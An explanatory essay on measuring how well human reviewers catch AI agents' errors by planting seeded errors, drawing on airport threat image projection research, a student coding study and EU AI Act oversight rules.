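The department would start by listing ways the agent has failed. It might have matched an invoice to an order for the wrong goods, left a duplicate off its list, or filed a credit note as a cancelled invoice. Errors that nobody has caught can't be on the department's list, so if the department seeds only listed errors, it will probably overestimate how much the clerk catches. To add errors that got past the clerk, the department can use suppliers' complaints and have an expert thoroughly recheck some accepted invoices.

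Next, someone alters correct work to create each type of error. The altered match needs the agent's usual confident explanation, or it will stand out. A second person should confirm that the result is wrong and that the clerk has access to the evidence of the error.

The altered version should exist only in the review queue, while the accounts keep the original. Once the clerk has accepted or rejected the altered version, the software reveals that the error was planted and presents the original for review. This keeps the planted error from reaching a supplier, even if the clerk misses it.

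The software records whether the clerk noticed each error and whether the clerk corrected it. Measuring correction means waiting for the clerk to finish the repair, which wastes time, so the department might do this for only some of the errors. The software also needs to record how often the clerk objects to invoices that are correct, because otherwise a clerk who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

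Results for a hypothetical audit might look like this.

| Seeded error | Planted | Noticed | Corrected | Detection rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order for the wrong goods | 50 | 40 | 38 | 80% (69–91) |
| Duplicate missing from the list | 50 | 20 | 18 | 40% (26–54) |
| Credit note filed as a cancellation | 50 | 10 | 6 | 20% (9–31) |

The clerk noticed 70 of the 150 errors, or 47 per cent, but that average depends on the department having planted equal numbers of each type. If 80 per cent of the agent's real errors were wrong goods, 15 per cent missing duplicates and 5 per cent misfiled credit notes, the clerk would notice about 71 per cent of them and correct about 67 per cent. With an agent that gets nine invoices in ten right, about 3.3 per cent of all invoices would still be wrong after the clerk's review. The department should still report each type separately, because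 a misfiled credit note may do far more damage than a wrong match.

### How many seeded errors are enough

If a clerk notices a share d of n seeded errors, the 95 per cent interval extends on either side of d by about

1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n)

With 100 seeded errors and a detection rate of 50 per cent, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points, so the true rate could be between about 40 and 60 per cent. With 25 errors the margin is about 20 points, and with 400 it is about 5. A department that wants a margin of 10 points for each type of error may need to seed 100 errors of each type.

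The formula fails when the clerk catches everything, because it then gives a margin of zero. A clerk who misses one error in ten has about a 4 per cent chance of catching 30 in a row, so a perfect score on 30 errors is only weak evidence of excellent checking. The formula also assumes the results are independent. A hundred errors split between two clerks are little evidence of how well the department's other clerks check.

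Real errors take longer to collect than planted ones. An agent that gets 99 per cent of invoices right makes about 100 errors in 10,000 invoices, which would take 250 working days at forty a day. An expert would also have to recheck every invoice to find the errors the clerk missed, which would take nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. Planting two errors a day would produce 100 in 50 working days.

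There is less reason to seed errors when an agent is near its reliability frontier. The finance department's agent gets one task in ten wrong, so 1,000 tasks contain about 100 real errors, and an expert could recheck all 1,000 tasks in about 167 hours. This is much more work than seeding, but the errors are certain to be realistic.

### How seeding changes vigilance

People catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so seeding errors can make a clerk look more vigilant than they usually are. In the signal detection model used earlier, a clerk with a sensitivity of 2 catches 42 per cent of the errors made by a 99 per cent reliable agent, if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Planting errors in two of the day's forty invoices raises the share of invoices that are wrong from 1 to about 6 per cent. If the clerk adjusted perfectly to the new rate, they would catch about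 76 per cent of errors. With a 90 per cent reliable agent, the same seeding would raise the share caught only from 84 to about 89 per cent.

This is a problem if the department plants errors for a month and then stops, because the 76 per cent then describes only that month. If the department keeps planting errors indefinitely, the extra vigilance is a benefit, and the audit measures how the clerk performs under usual working conditions.

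A department that wants to disturb the work less can plant errors less often. If ten clerks each review forty invoices a day and one invoice in 200 contains a planted error, the department still gets 100 planted errors in 50 working days, and the model's detection rate rises only from 42 to about 50 per cent. The department would know how well the group performs, but very little about any one clerk. It could also hold back the results until the audit ends, since feedback may improve checking. However, clerks who don't know which errors were planted will think the agent is worse than it is.

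### Airport screening

Airports have tested their security screeners with false threats for many years. Threat image projection software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items to the scans of passengers' bags. It usually does this to between 1 and 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was false. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Britain regulates the use of the technique for cabin baggage, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, and the company has supported the programme for more than 20 years.

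*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether these scores are meaningful. It analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It first measured how consistently the scores separate good screeners from poor ones, using the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. A common minimum is 0.7 for judging groups, but 0.8 or more for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

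In most periods, a screener had to see roughly 100 images for the scores to reach 0.7. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481. The number of images needed rose over the four years because screeners came to detect more than 90 per cent of them, which left little difference between screeners to measure. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90 per cent.

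They then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did well on projected images also did better in these tests, and a score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50 per cent higher odds of catching the item. But screeners caught only 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected images. The score is therefore more useful for comparing screeners, or the same screeners over time, than for estimating what share of real weapons they would find.

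One reason for the gap may be that the false threats look fake. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) warns that such images could undermine the technique. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large collection of threats that represents what screeners need to find. Seeded invoices could also be recognizable, for example if the person who writes them always uses round numbers.

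It is harder to show that projecting images makes screeners better at finding real threats. Screeners got better at detecting the images over the four years, but training, experience and familiarity with the images could all have contributed, and the study had no comparison group working without projected images. The airport system also couldn't measure false alarms properly, because screeners reject many bags for legitimate reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid. A finance department can measure false alarms more easily, because someone investigates each rejected invoice and can record whether the invoice was correct.

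Feedback can also create a false sense of safety. A screener who learns that a bag contains no projected image may assume that it contains no threat, and a clerk who has just found a seeded error may approve the original without looking at it. Covert tests avoid this problem. The department could run a similar test by having a cooperative supplier send an invoice with a mistake in it, which would test the agent and the clerk together.

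### Attention checks in programming

Researchers have begun to try the same idea on users of AI. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied 55 students in a first-year programming course as they solved a problem with a tool that suggested code one line at a time. Students could press tab to accept a suggestion. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as a line that decreased a counter the student needed to increase. Students who accepted such a line failed an "attention check".

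Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the tab key also failed more checks (a correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation is built into the measures, because someone who accepts everything will accept every planted error, and each of those acceptances may also count towards the tab rate. The correlation shows that students who used the key often weren't screening out the bad lines, but accepting most suggestions would be sensible if nearly all of them were good. A better test of judgement would compare how often each student accepted good and bad lines.

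Reading time was a weaker signal. Students who looked at suggestions longer failed somewhat fewer checks, but the correlation was only −0.26. Mitchell and colleagues propose monitoring whether reviewers speed up while still approving as much as before. That could reveal a change, but this result suggests it would be a poor substitute for measuring detection.

Failing the checks was only weakly related to how well the students' finished programs worked (−0.17). One possible reason is that students could accept a wrong line and fix it after a test failed. Hutchison and colleagues counted an immediate edit as a rejection but did not analyse later corrections. An audit of overseers should therefore follow a seeded error until the person submits the work. The study involved beginners working on one problem in a single session, so it can't show how often professionals would catch errors.

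No company seems to have published results from a permanent programme that plants errors in agents' work and tracks whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands comes closest, but it was a single study of paid testers. Mitchell and colleagues support their proposal with research on airport screening, so the proposal is still untested for overseeing agents.

### What the AI Act requires

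Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. Under an amending regulation signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the delay is partly due to late technical standards. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were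 still working on the rest. An agent that matches invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants generally would.

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure the rate. A regulator could argue that showing that oversight is "effective" requires measuring it, and the coming standards might state this. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. In a study by Bahner and colleagues, most students who were only warned about the aid still missed its first failure.

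For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person catches 60 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 16 per cent get through. If the same lookalikes fool both people, 40 per cent get through. The second check may therefore add little, and estimating its benefit requires measuring how often both people make the same mistake.

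### Whether oversight rules give false assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms in ways the evidence suggests they can't. Green is concerned that such rules create a "false sense of security" and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) raises a similar concern about US policy, where human review is becoming the default safeguard for government AI.

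The harm Green describes can occur even if reviewers catch some errors. Suppose an agency will tolerate errors in 2 per cent of cases. It believes its reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors, so it buys a system that is 90 per cent reliable. If the reviewers actually catch 39 per cent, errors will get through in 6.1 per cent of cases. That is fewer than the 10 per cent that would get through without review, but the agency would not have bought the system without the reviewers.

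Defenders of these rules can reply that human review is only one safeguard among several. Article 14 describes it as a way to reduce risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, and IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also says it isn't a catchall. Human review can also give someone affected by a decision a person to appeal to, which a detection rate doesn't measure. These reasons support keeping human review, but they don't justify assuming that it catches errors. Green proposes that agencies provide evidence that oversight works before they adopt a system, which would answer much of the criticism without removing the reviewer.

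### What would satisfy a sceptical auditor

An auditor should want results from the regular reviewers, working at their usual pace and on their usual screen. The department should choose the types of error and the lowest acceptable detection rate before the test begins, so that it can't lower the standard afterwards. It should report detection, correction and false alarms for each type of error, with the number of errors each figure is based on.

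The auditor also needs evidence that the seeded errors resemble real ones. One test is to give an experienced clerk a mixture of seeded and real errors and ask which are which. If the clerk does much better than chance, the seeded errors are too artificial. The clerk shouldn't be one of those being audited, because the test might teach them to recognize seeded errors.

Rechecking real work is another test. On the earlier figures, a clerk who reviews 1,000 invoices accepts 895, of which 40 are wrong. An expert who rechecks a random 200 of the accepted invoices should find about nine errors. If the expert finds 25, the audit's estimate of the clerk's detection rate or the agent's reliability is probably too high. The expert may miss errors too, so it helps to use evidence the clerk didn't have, such as suppliers' own statements.

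Finally, the auditor should compare the rate of uncaught errors with the agent's error rate without a reviewer and with the error rate of people doing the same work by hand. Catching 60 per cent of errors may be enough if the agent rarely errs, but far too little if it errs often. The department would also have to repeat the audit after a major update, because a new model may make different kinds of mistakes.

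### Surveillance and cost

Planting errors in people's work is a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge employees' performance, and airports already do. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. Hutchison and colleagues didn't tell students about the planted suggestions in advance, but a university ethics board had approved the deception and the students had agreed to take part in a study. Employees have less freedom to refuse than those students did, but an employer can tell them that it plants errors without saying when, as airports do.

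Scores based on a few seeded errors are also too inconsistent for judging individuals. If clerks were like the airport's screeners, each would need to be tested on about 214 seeded errors before their scores were consistent enough to justify compulsory retraining, which would take 107 working days at two a day. Team results require fewer seeded errors per person and are usually enough to show that the screen or the training needs to change.

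High stakes can also make a measure less reliable by giving people a reason to aim for it. Mitchell and colleagues cite this effect, known as Goodhart's law. If clerks' pay depends on finding three types of planted error, they may look for those three and neglect other errors. Changing the types regularly makes this harder, but keeping individual scores out of pay decisions removes much of the incentive.

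Auditing the oversight of simple work takes a modest amount of time. If each seeded error takes 15 minutes to prepare and two to review, 100 of them take about 28 hours. Suppose the audit leads to a change that raises the clerk's detection rate from 60 to 70 per cent. With four errors a day and 50 minutes saved for each extra one caught, the change saves 20 minutes a day and recovers the time spent on the audit in 85 working days. With a 99 per cent reliable agent, that would take about 850 days, so the audit would be worthwhile only if each uncaught error did more damage than the loss of 50 minutes. Seeding a large programming job would take much longer, because someone has to hide a plausible defect in code that spans many files.
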